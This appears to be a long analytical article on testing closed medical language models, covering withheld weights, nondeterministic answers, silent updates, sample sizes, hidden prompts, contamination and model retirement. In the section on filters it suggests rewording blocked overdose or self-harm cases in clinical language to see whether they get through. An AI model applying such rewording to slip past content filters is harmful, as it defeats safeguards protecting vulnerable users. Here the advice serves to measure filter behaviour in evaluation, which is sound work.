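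McKinney and colleagues did not release the remaining code or the model. They wrote that most of the system used components Google had already made public, and that the rest, which mainly moved data and coordinated training on Google's own computers, would be of little use to anyone else. They gave four reasons for keeping the model private. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. Nobody had settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm. Developers need to earn money from medical technology to keep producing it. A model's weights can also reveal information about the patients in its training data.

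With the addendum, another group could attempt a replication by training its own version on the OPTIMAM images, but it could not reproduce the published result without the American images and the trained model. McKinney and colleagues did not respond to the suggestion that they release the predictions and correct answers, which was the easiest proposal to carry out and the hardest to argue against. With a score and an outcome for each woman, an outsider could have recalculated the AUC, tried other thresholds and looked for errors that clustered in one group, without needing the model or the images. A table of scores and outcomes carries some privacy risk, but far less than the mammograms do.

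### Which reasons justify keeping the weights private?

Three of the reply's seven authors later worked on Med-PaLM 2, and some of the wording carried over. In both texts, the writers say they kept the article "accessible to a clinical and general scientific audience". In the code-availability statement for Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues say they withheld the code and weights because of the safety implications of unmonitored medical use, intellectual property and commercial viability. The arguments about patient privacy, in-house infrastructure and medical device law come from the earlier dispute.

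Releasing a model's weights creates a real danger of unmonitored use. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and offer the model to patients as a doctor, and the owner cannot monitor or recall the copies. Med-PaLM 2 makes consequential mistakes. Physicians rated 90.6% of its answers to questions designed to provoke harmful or biased responses as having a low risk of harm, so nearly one in ten did not meet that standard.

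Whether withholding the weights protects patients depends on what people use instead. When Singhal and colleagues published their article on Med-PaLM 2, anyone could already ask GPT-4 for medical advice. The researchers compared the two models on 140 consumer health questions, and physicians rated them similarly on most measures but judged Med-PaLM 2 significantly less likely to cause harm. If that result holds, keeping Med-PaLM 2 private left the public with a riskier alternative. Google has since released the weights of other medical models, including the MedGemma family, so it evidently does not consider the danger decisive in every case. Safety is a reason for some caution about releasing a capable medical model, but there is little evidence that withholding the weights prevents harm.

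The worry about unmonitored use does not support keeping outside testers away, because a test under the owner's supervision is monitored. Singhal and colleagues say they are already working with research partners and healthcare organisations to validate MedLM, but the company chooses those partners. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quoted one critic who objected that, without a requirement for independent testing, everyone else has to take the company's word that it has evaluated the system adequately.

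Patient privacy is a stronger reason for withholding the breast-screening model than for withholding Med-PaLM 2. Google trained the breast-screening model on private mammograms, but it fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on exam questions and consumer health questions, and Singhal and colleagues do not cite privacy as a reason not to release it. Privacy is also a weaker reason for Med-PaLM M, which learned its medical tasks from public datasets without patients' names. A base model trained on the web may still have learned personal details, but so may every open-weight language model.

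Keeping the weights private does not remove the risk that a model trained on patient records will reveal them. Toma, Senkaiahliyan and colleagues (2023) warn in *To safely deploy generative AI in health care, models must be open* that the right prompts might draw medical records out of such a model, and this attack needs only API access. Differential privacy would reduce the risk whether people have the weights or only an API, but it usually makes the model less accurate. For a model trained on identifiable records, privacy is a good reason to hold back the weights until someone has tested how much they reveal. A small number of approved testers who sign an agreement and send in their own cases add very little to the risk.

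Commercial value is the most obvious reason and probably the hardest to answer. A company that has paid to train a model loses much of its advantage if rivals can download it, and no principle of science obliges a company to give away its product. McKinney and colleagues compared medical AI with drugs and medical hardware, whose makers also need to recover their costs. The comparison only partly supports their case, because drug companies protect their income without controlling who may study the product. A hospital can buy an approved drug and run its own trial, and competitors can learn what the compound is from the patent. A developer could likewise keep its weights private and sell access to the model on terms that let buyers test it and publish their findings.

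Training code that depends on a company's in-house infrastructure may be useless elsewhere, but that is a weak reason to withhold the trained model, which needs far less computing power to run than to train. Large models can still be difficult to run. The largest version of Med-PaLM M has 562 billion weights, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each, more than most hospitals could handle. The smallest has 12 billion, which take up about 24 gigabytes and could fit on a single powerful graphics card. A university with access to a computing centre could run either. If the weights are too large for anyone outside the company to use, the company can run outsiders' tests for them, so infrastructure is no reason to refuse independent testing.

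Medical device law is some reason not to release a finished diagnostic tool, because people will probably use published software that reads mammograms on patients, whether or not a regulator has reviewed it. Since 2020, however, Google has shared medical models without asking regulators to approve them. CXR Foundation is free to download but makes no diagnosis by itself, and Google sold access to MedLM under terms that forbade medical device use. A company can enforce such terms more easily on its own servers than on downloaded weights, so device law is a stronger argument against open release than against an API. It is a weak argument against testing a model on stored images when the results reach no patient, which is how Google itself evaluated the breast-screening system.

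Commercial value is therefore the strongest reason for keeping weights private, and privacy is a good reason when a model was trained on patient records. Safety and device law justify caution mainly for tools that people could use directly on patients. All of these reasons concern what happens when a company loses control of a copy, so they don't rule out supervised tests, in which outsiders supply the cases and the owner keeps the model.

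### What access to MedLM allowed

Google did offer some outsiders a version of Med-PaLM 2, called MedLM. According to Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview*, it was generally available in the United States, Brazil and Singapore, but only to "a limited group of customers". Anyone else had to ask a Google Cloud account team for access. The terms barred customers from using MedLM for clinical purposes, for medical advice or in any way that requires a medical device regulator's approval. For example, they could not have it scan patient records for signs of stroke or sepsis and alert a doctor. Google recommended it for answering medical questions and drafting summaries, which a qualified person had to review.

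Google allowed research that did not involve clinical use, so an approved hospital could have tested MedLM on exam questions or invented cases. Google also required customers to evaluate the model's performance and safety for their own purposes. But the ban on clinical use kept them from learning how the model would affect the care of actual patients, which is what a hospital most needs to know before relying on it.

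Customers could not use MedLM to check the published results for Med-PaLM 2 either, because Google had tuned MedLM further to suit customers' needs. Google Cloud also said that both versions of MedLM, medium and large, would "continue to be refreshed over the product lifecycle", so a hospital that repeated its own test a few months later might have been testing a changed model. The headline score of 86.5% was even harder to check, because it came from a version of Med-PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned only on MedQA. The general version scored 85.4%. If a customer had put the 1,273 MedQA test questions to MedLM and got 82%, they could not have told whether the shortfall came from the extra tuning, a later refresh, different instructions or an error in the article.

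In the bedside test, Med-PaLM 2 searched the web, summarised what it found and used the summaries to write its final answer. MedLM did not have this ability built in. A customer could have rebuilt the procedure from the published instructions, but the search results would have changed by then.

### Research that had to leave Med-PaLM out

Before Google offered even this much access, most researchers tested whichever models they could reach. Singhal and colleagues note that API access to OpenAI's GPT models prompted a number of studies of their medical knowledge. OpenAI had not released the weights of those models, so the studies depended on access to the running system.

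*Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how far language models could help in that specialty. The researchers, most of them radiation oncologists at hospitals in St. Gallen and Bern, wrote 70 multiple-choice questions and 25 open-ended ones. They described Med-PaLM as one of the most powerful medical models and cited Google's claim that Med-PaLM 2 answered exam questions at an expert level, but said they could not include Med-PaLM because it was not available to the public.

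They instead tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which had no special medical training. It got 40 of the 70 multiple-choice questions right (57%), doing best on physics (11 of 14) and worst on clinical questions (22 of 44). Six radiation oncologists, who did not know that a machine had written the answers, rated its 25 open-ended answers. All six found 12 of them at least acceptable for correctness and 10 at least acceptable for usefulness.

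One of ChatGPT's worst answers was to a calculation that radiation oncologists use to compare treatment schedules. Dennstädt and colleagues asked it to convert 20 doses of 3 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, into the equivalent total for a course given in doses of 2 gray. The correct answer was 75 gray, and ChatGPT gave 240. Google had reported that its medical models did far better than GPT-3.5 on general medical exams, but those exams do not show whether medical training would have prevented this mistake. The researchers already had the question and the correct answer, and needed only access to Google's models to test them on it.

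## What can be tested when outsiders can only send queries to the model?

If Google had let Dennstädt and colleagues send queries to Med-PaLM, they could have found out in minutes whether it also got the gray conversion wrong. But they would not have known which version of the model answered, what instructions Google had put before their question, or whether similar questions were in the training data. Testers with query access can see how a system responds to the cases they send, but they learn much less about why it responds that way or whether it will respond the same way next month.

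### What queries can measure

The simplest test measures accuracy on new cases. A hospital can send the model cases whose correct answers it already knows and count how many the model gets right.

A tester can look for errors that affect some patients more than others either by comparing accuracy between groups, or by sending the same written case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex, and checking whether the advice changes. The second method needs fewer cases because everything else stays the same. However, the tester has to send each version several times, because the model can give different advice on an identical case.

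Testers can measure how much a model's answers depend on wording by asking the same question in several ways. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* tested five instructions from an earlier study, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, on 518 exam questions and the cases of 90 real patients with rare diseases. It ran every combination 100 times on three models. The answers varied less for the real patients than for the exam questions, so tests on exam questions may exaggerate the variation. Consistency did not correlate with accuracy, so a model that gives the same answer each time may still be wrong.

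A model's confidence is harder to measure. A tester can ask a model how sure it is and calculate an AUC from the replies, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that the stated figure may not match the probability the model assigned to its answer. Some APIs return those probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints (each one model served by one company) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

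### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 0.5. The higher-scoring one has a 62% chance at T = 1 and a 92% chance at T = 0.2. At T = 0 the server always takes the token with the highest score, so the answer should never change.

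Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' queries in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. A model's token scores for one user's question therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

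Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation to batch size. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

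The fix slows the server down. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Anyone running an open-weight model can choose to accept the slowdown, but only the owner of a closed model can make that choice. Some owners do not even let users set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports for GPT-5.

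These numerical differences most affect questions for which the model gives competing answers similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and types of chip and found that the differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8.

### How much medical answers vary

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, April 2026, later revised) tested five small models by asking each one 100 consumer health questions, ten times per question, at a temperature of 0.2. Four were open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and MedGemma 1.5 4B), and the fifth was OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-nano. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of answers were worded differently from the model's other answers to the same question. Their meaning seemed to change much less. Repeated answers scored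 0.94 to 0.97 on a similarity scale that goes up to 1, and the closed model was no more or less consistent than the open ones.

The similarity figure is limited evidence that a model's answers are consistent, because the scale gives high scores to almost any two answers on the same topic. When Buskila compared five models' answers with the reference answers, all five scored about 0.85 for similarity, but their average correctness scores, assigned by another language model, ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. In one case MedGemma named the wrong gene as the cause of an inherited bone disease. If a model named the right gene in one run and the wrong one in the next, the similarity score might barely fall.

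A better test is to ask doctors whether a model's repeated answers to the same question would lead a patient to the same conclusion. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* describes such a protocol, in which two experts jointly read five answers to each of 79 questions and ignore differences in wording.

In other medical tests, the consistency of models' answers to repeated queries varied widely. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent, and a study on head and neck cancer in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. More recently, *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reported good agreement across three attempts at a laboratory medicine exam, though a few answers changed.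 Readers cannot use these studies to rank the models because the questions and definitions of consistency differed.

Variation between runs also affects published accuracy figures. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test, at temperature 0, varied by double-digit percentages. A figure from a single run may therefore be higher than the model's typical accuracy.

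### When the model itself changes

Batching and sampling produce random variation around a fixed model. In a silent update, the company replaces the model, or something around it, without telling users. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), where several groups of scientists discuss the use of language models in research, one group reports that it could no longer reproduce its own results while revising a paper for a journal. The group thought the company had probably changed the model but could not confirm it. It also cites a study by Yax and colleagues, who could not replicate their results on ChatGPT and GPT-4 after three months. Neither case was clinical, but a hospital testing a closed model could have the same problem.

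An outsider can sometimes detect an update to a model cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly at random around an average, but an update shifts the average. The researchers found 37 suspected changes. None were on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, but GPT-4o showed one on Microsoft's Azure service. All but three involved open-weight models that companies were hosting for customers, so open models can also change when someone else runs them. Of the companies the researchers asked about the changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

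This method requires an API that returns probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only text. It uses short inputs for which a model's two most likely first tokens are tied, so that the reply varies between them even at temperature 0. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the reply stops varying. Of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company, Together AI, that it had started redirecting requests for one model to a different model.

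Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters to patients. A hospital could rerun its clinical test whenever one of them detects a change, but both can miss a fault that affects only some requests. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks.

### Worked example: has accuracy fallen from 80% to 75%?

Suppose a hospital measured a model's accuracy at 80% in January and wants to know in June whether it has dropped to 75%. If it uses different cases each time, the number it needs in each sample is

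n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 cases in January and the same number in June. The formula also applies to comparisons between groups of patients, so a hospital needs about 1,090 men and 1,090 women to detect a difference between 80% accuracy for men and 75% for women.

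Using the same cases both times lowers the number, because it removes the chance that the June cases were simply harder. Only the cases whose result changes now matter. Let b be the share that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right:

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose there are 100 cases. The model always gets 65 right and 10 wrong. It gets another five right in January but wrong in June because of an update. On the remaining 20, it is right half the time, at random. Its average accuracy is therefore 80% in January and 75% in June. Between one run in January and one in June, ten cases on average go from right to wrong (the five affected by the update and five of the random ones), and five go from wrong to right. This gives b = 0.10 and c = 0.05, so the hospital needs about 460 cases.

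That amount of random change is realistic. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 answered 208 of 335 questions correctly on its first attempt and 201 on its second. It went from wrong to right on 20 questions, so it must have gone from right to wrong on 27. About 14% of the questions switched between right and wrong, although the total score fell by only seven.

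Averaging several runs of each case reduces the random part of the variance. In the example, the variance in the brackets is 0.1475, of which 0.10 is random and 0.0475 comes from the update. With m runs per case, it becomes 0.0475 + 0.10/m. Repeated runs help less when the samples are separate, because most of the variance then comes from some cases being harder than others.

| Runs per case | Cases in each of two separate samples | Cases if the hospital reuses them |
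|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 460 |
| 5 | 840 | 210 |
| 10 | 810 | 180 |

An analysis that treats ten runs on 180 cases as 1,800 separate cases will make the result look far more certain than it is. Even with unlimited runs, the hospital in this example would need about 150 cases.

### Hidden instructions, filters and search results

Most companies put hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, before what the user types into a chatbot. If these instructions limit the length of answers, a tester who asks for a list of possible diagnoses may get three instead of eight and conclude that the model missed the other five. A comparison of two chatbots may reflect their instructions more than their models. The instructions can also change without notice. In three incidents in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on X received answers affected by an altered system prompt.

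A tester can look for hidden instructions by sending the same cases through the chatbot and the API. A consistent difference in length, caution or refusals suggests that something besides the model is affecting the answers, although the chatbot and the API may also use different versions of the model. Some chatbots adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so each case needs a new session with any memory feature turned off.

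Filters block or alter some questions and answers. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 100 cases and the model gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy is 80% if the tester leaves out the blocked cases and 72% if the tester counts them as failures. Blocked cases may cluster in topics such as overdose and self-harm, where a doctor most needs an answer. The tester should report both figures, list the blocked cases by topic and try rewording them in clinical language. If a reworded case gets through, the filter was probably reacting to the original wording.

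Many medical tools also search the web or a library before answering, and the sources they find can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) put 130 neurology questions to three models from the search company Perplexity, four times each. They then repeated the test with searches restricted to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one.

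| Model | Correct with open web search | Correct with restricted search |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The gain is probably close to a best case, because the questions came from the academy's own guidelines, which are published on those sites. Still, it shows that a company could change a product's accuracy considerably by changing its list of sources, without changing the model. Testers can save the links cited with each answer and check whether the mix of sources changes over time, but a tool may not cite every source it retrieved.

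A service may also store its answers and reuse them. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool the researchers also tested, returned identical answers all four times, possibly for this reason. If so, the identical answers don't show that the model itself is consistent.

### Was the test in the training data?

Outsiders have several ways to look for data contamination through an API, and each can miss it.

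Outsiders can test whether a model saw a question during training by giving it the first half and checking whether it can complete the second. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* used this method on medical question sets. The text written by OpenAI's models was typically only 20% to 25% similar to the real second half, while several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, came closer. A close match is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but a poor match proves little, since a model may have learned the answer without being able to recite the question, or a filter may stop it from reciting text.

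Another approach uses the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. If a model does much better on questions published before its cutoff than on later ones, contamination is a likely reason, though the later questions may also be harder. This comparison needs questions from both sides of the cutoff. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* used 67 cases from textbooks published between 2020 and 2023, too early for a clean comparison on any of the models it tested.

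Researchers can check for contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test data, by comparing versions of the model with different training cutoffs. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* compared three versions of GPT-4 on antibody data from 2022. The versions that could have been trained on the data did not consistently outperform the one that could not, which the researchers took as a sign that contamination was unlikely. But OpenAI may have made other changes between versions that could hide the effect of contamination.

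Contamination, meaning that test questions were in a model's training data, can raise scores. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* reports signs of it in about 25% of the questions for MedGemma-27B and 12% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models were less accurate on a set of 200 questions without such signs.

Even someone who has the training data can miss overlaps with test questions by searching only for exact copies. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* checked 30,058 examples intended for fine-tuning against ten public medical test sets and removed 4,015 (13.4%). Only 188 of those contained an exact copy of a test question, and the rest shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with one. The study could not search the base model's training data, so it could not rule out contamination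 there.

Using cases that were never public avoids most of the problem. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* used 90 unpublished rare-disease cases from patients at one hospital, which sent them through a secure, approved version of the API. The secure API also matters for later tests, because if a company trains on its users' queries, cases sent in January could be in the training data by June.

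### Which claims survive with a closed model?

In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues proposed a framework that matches a model's openness to the kind of claim a researcher wants to make. The clinical examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of claim | Clinical example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happened at least once | The system recommended a dangerous dose | Enough | Enough |
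| A suggestion that someone can check | The system proposed a diagnosis that a genetic test confirmed | Enough | Enough |
| Performance | The system is right for 80% of these patients | Only if the version is fixed | Enough |
| Comparison | This model is better than that one | Only if the version is fixed and the model's part in the result is clear | Enough |
| Explanation from behaviour | The model misses sepsis because it overlooks details late in the notes | Only if, in addition, the owner provides information such as probabilities | Enough |
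| Explanation from the model's internals | These internal signals lead the model to miss sepsis | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may need training data or code |

Outsiders who can only send queries can document harms in a closed model without the owner's help, because a record of one dangerous answer stays true even if the model later changes. Readers care about a reported accuracy of 80% only if it predicts how the system will do on the next patient, which it may not do after such a change.

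Michaelov and colleagues say that performance claims would hold if a company let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable time and gave credible assurances that it was doing both. They know of no company that does all of this, and they conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison or explanation. They tell researchers to use an open-weight model where one would be adequate.

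That conclusion is right for an article claiming that language models can diagnose a disease, but too strict for a hospital deciding whether to buy a product. The hospital does not need to know whether the model, the hidden instructions or the search tool produced a good answer, as long as the whole product keeps working. Michaelov and colleagues say that researchers could evaluate a closed system as a complete product if its version were stable. Dated snapshots partly meet this condition, and the absence of detected changes on OpenAI's endpoints suggests that at least some of them stay the same. A hospital that tests a snapshot, keeps its cases private and repeats the test regularly can learn a good deal about the product it is using, until the company withdraws that version.

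## How long does a result stay checkable before the model is withdrawn?

Outsiders can repeat a test of a closed model only while its owner keeps that version available. Recent versions have often lasted between one and two years, and a paper on one of them may spend much of that time in peer review.

### From release to retirement

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. Anthropic fully supports active models and no longer updates legacy ones. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has recommended a replacement and set a retirement date, after which requests to the model fail. OpenAI uses similar stages but has no legacy stage.

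Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is not long for a hospital that has to collect several hundred cases and find doctors to grade the answers. OpenAI promises six months for most models, but on October 14, 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. A user on the OpenAI Developer Forum complained that this broke the company's own rule.

| Model | Released | End of access | Months available |
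|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| text-bison (PaLM 2) | May 2023 | April 2025 | 23 |
| MedLM | December 2023 | September 2025 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, first version | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (due) | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 (due) | 2 |

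The dates for GPT-4 come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when products lose support. The other dates come from the companies' notices or copies of those notices.

A company can point a model's general name, or alias, at a newer version. In January 2026, for example, Google switched the alias "gemini-pro-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. A company can also redirect the name of a model it has withdrawn. Eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, Google was answering all requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists the same plan for Gemini 4 Argon from December 15.

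Redirecting requests from a withdrawn model to another one can mislead a researcher more than an error message, which shows that the original model is gone. After a redirect, the old program still runs and returns plausible answers, so a researcher who missed the announcement may conclude that the published result failed to reproduce.

Even a researcher who knowingly switches to the replacement model may be unable to keep the original settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and Google deprecated it in July.

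### The end of PaLM 2 and MedLM

Google withdrew PaLM 2 in two steps because it offered the model through two services. It closed the first, the PaLM API, on August 15, 2024, and users lost both the standard models and any versions they had tuned. Google Cloud kept offering text-bison, the PaLM 2 text model, until April 21, 2025. Google describes retired models as permanently deactivated. It recommended that text-bison users move to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google shut that model down on June 1, 2026.

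Google's *MedLM model card* dates MedLM, the version of Med-PaLM 2 for selected customers, to December 13, 2023. A reply in arthurbrenno's thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, on Google Cloud's forum, said that access would end on September 29, 2025. The journal article on Med-PaLM 2 also appeared in 2025, so even readers whom Google approved as customers had only months to try MedLM.

Nobody outside Google can now rerun a study that used text-bison, not even the people who published it. Others can still check the scoring if the researchers saved the model's answers. Otherwise, readers can check only the arithmetic in the published paper.

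MedLM's withdrawal made less difference to whether outsiders could check ELIXR, the chest X-ray system, because they could never send it X-rays through a text API. Before the withdrawal, an approved customer could have used MedLM to approximate only the last step of report checking, which works from text alone.

Independent researchers can lose access to a model while the team that published a result with it can still use it. Google blocks new users from a cloud model one month before retiring it. In September 2026 it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, though it said the models were not deprecated. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reports getting an error from a new account while Google's documentation still listed the model as available.

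### How much published research is affected?

The best count comes from *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026). The team, based mainly at the Medical College of Wisconsin, searched PubMed for original research from 2022 onwards that mentioned AI or language models. An extraction program built on GPT-4o then read 61,077 abstracts and listed every existing language model that each study's researchers had applied to a biomedical task. It found at least one such model in 8,506 abstracts.

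The team standardised the names, dropped those too general to match a single model, such as "ChatGPT", and kept the 50 most used models. That left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. A paper that compares five models counts five times, so the study's percentages are of mentions, not papers. For each mention, the team calculated the time between the paper's publication and the model's retirement, using the companies' published dates.

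Closed commercial models accounted for 77.7% of mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. The other 10.1% were products such as OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot, which have no public version history. OpenAI's models alone made up 65.7%.

In 3,715 mentions (41.6%), the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. The median gap was 538 days. In 256 mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper came out. The abstract includes these 256 in the 41.6%, but the two groups do not overlap in the article's table of individual models. If the team counted the total as in the table, the combined share is 44.5%.

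A model can be retired before a paper that used it is published. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on August 13, 2025 and retired it 76 days later. Of the 172 papers that used the model, 57 came out after it was retired. GPT-5 is due to be retired on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release, so every paper that used it falls within the two-year limit. The article gives the number of these papers as 182 in its text and 170 in its table, one of several small inconsistencies that do not affect its overall findings.

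The companies have since carried out most of the retirements that the study listed for the end of 2026.

| Model | Papers | End date in the study | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | October 23, 2026 | Ended on that date |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | October 23, 2026 | Ended on that date |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 102 | October 23, 2026 | Ended on that date |
| o1 | 96 | October 23, 2026 | Ended on that date |
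| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | October 20, 2026 | Redirected to a newer model on the Gemini API since December 1 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | December 11, 2026 | Still due on that date |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None announced | Now due to end on January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 124 | None announced | Now due to end on January 14, 2027 |

On October 23 alone, OpenAI shut down models that account for 3,920 mentions, or 44% of the total. Including models that other companies have withdrawn, the share is now at least 52%. It will reach about 70% in mid-January, once GPT-5 and GPT-4o have been withdrawn. These shares are higher than the study's 41.6% partly because they include older papers whose model remained available for more than two years after publication, and partly because OpenAI had not yet announced an end date for GPT-4o when the team collected its data.

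### How reliable is the count?

Wolfrath and colleagues worked only from abstracts, which often give a family name such as "GPT-3.5" and leave the exact version to the methods section. Versions in one family can be withdrawn years apart. According to a list that a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo closed in September 2024, two years earlier than Wolfrath and colleagues assumed. People who used the ChatGPT website may also have lost access earlier than API users. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, eleven months before its end date in the API.

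The study had to leave out papers that named their model only as "ChatGPT", because nobody can assign that model a retirement date. Another research team would have even less chance of reproducing those papers than the ones counted, so the study understates how many papers used a model that has since been withdrawn.

Other limits make the percentages less alarming. Wolfrath and colleagues did not rerun any study, so nobody knows how many conclusions would have changed on a newer model. If a paper reports that GPT-4 summarises discharge notes well, researchers can still test that claim on a later model, although that is a different system. Many papers were already impossible to reproduce because the data was private or the code was not shared, and keeping the model available would not solve either problem.

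The study also depends on a closed model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the team ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Mamidgi (2026), in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, quotes a notice that Azure would retire this version on March 31, 2026. OpenAI's own API will drop it in January 2027. Two reviewers checked the extraction on 50 papers and put its accuracy at 96.2%. If the team chose those papers at random, only about seven of them would have mentioned a qualifying model, so the check gives little evidence of how often the program got a name wrong. But the abstracts are public, so another group could repeat the extraction with a different model or check a larger sample by hand.

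### Can anyone keep old versions available?

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models where results must stay repeatable for years, as in clinical guidelines or submissions to regulators, and storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the article. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which many archives can hold. Researchers should also record the software version and settings, since these can change the model's answers.

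Only the owner can archive a closed model. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes the promise as lasting "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it might not survive a bankruptcy or sale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no other AI company go this far, but that practical ways to give people access to old models were still needed.

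Preserving a model's weights does not by itself let outsiders check results. Requests to Anthropic's retired models normally fail, and the company says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. Preservation is still useful because a company that has deleted the weights can never make the model available again.

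Anthropic's main reason for retiring models is cost, which it says grows roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available to the public. That is a fair reason to stop offering an old model to millions of users, but a weaker one for refusing researchers, because checking a study may take a few thousand queries and nobody needs the answers within seconds. A company could load an old model for a few days each year and run all the requests that had come in. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to arrange it with the sales team, so an academic group can't plan a study around it.

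Researchers can save a model's answers without anyone's permission. A study that puts 1,000 cases to a model five times each and gets 500-word answers would produce about 15 megabytes of text. Another group could regrade the answers and recalculate the accuracy if it also had the questions, the correct answers and the date of each query. If the cases describe real patients, the researchers sometimes can't publish the answers.

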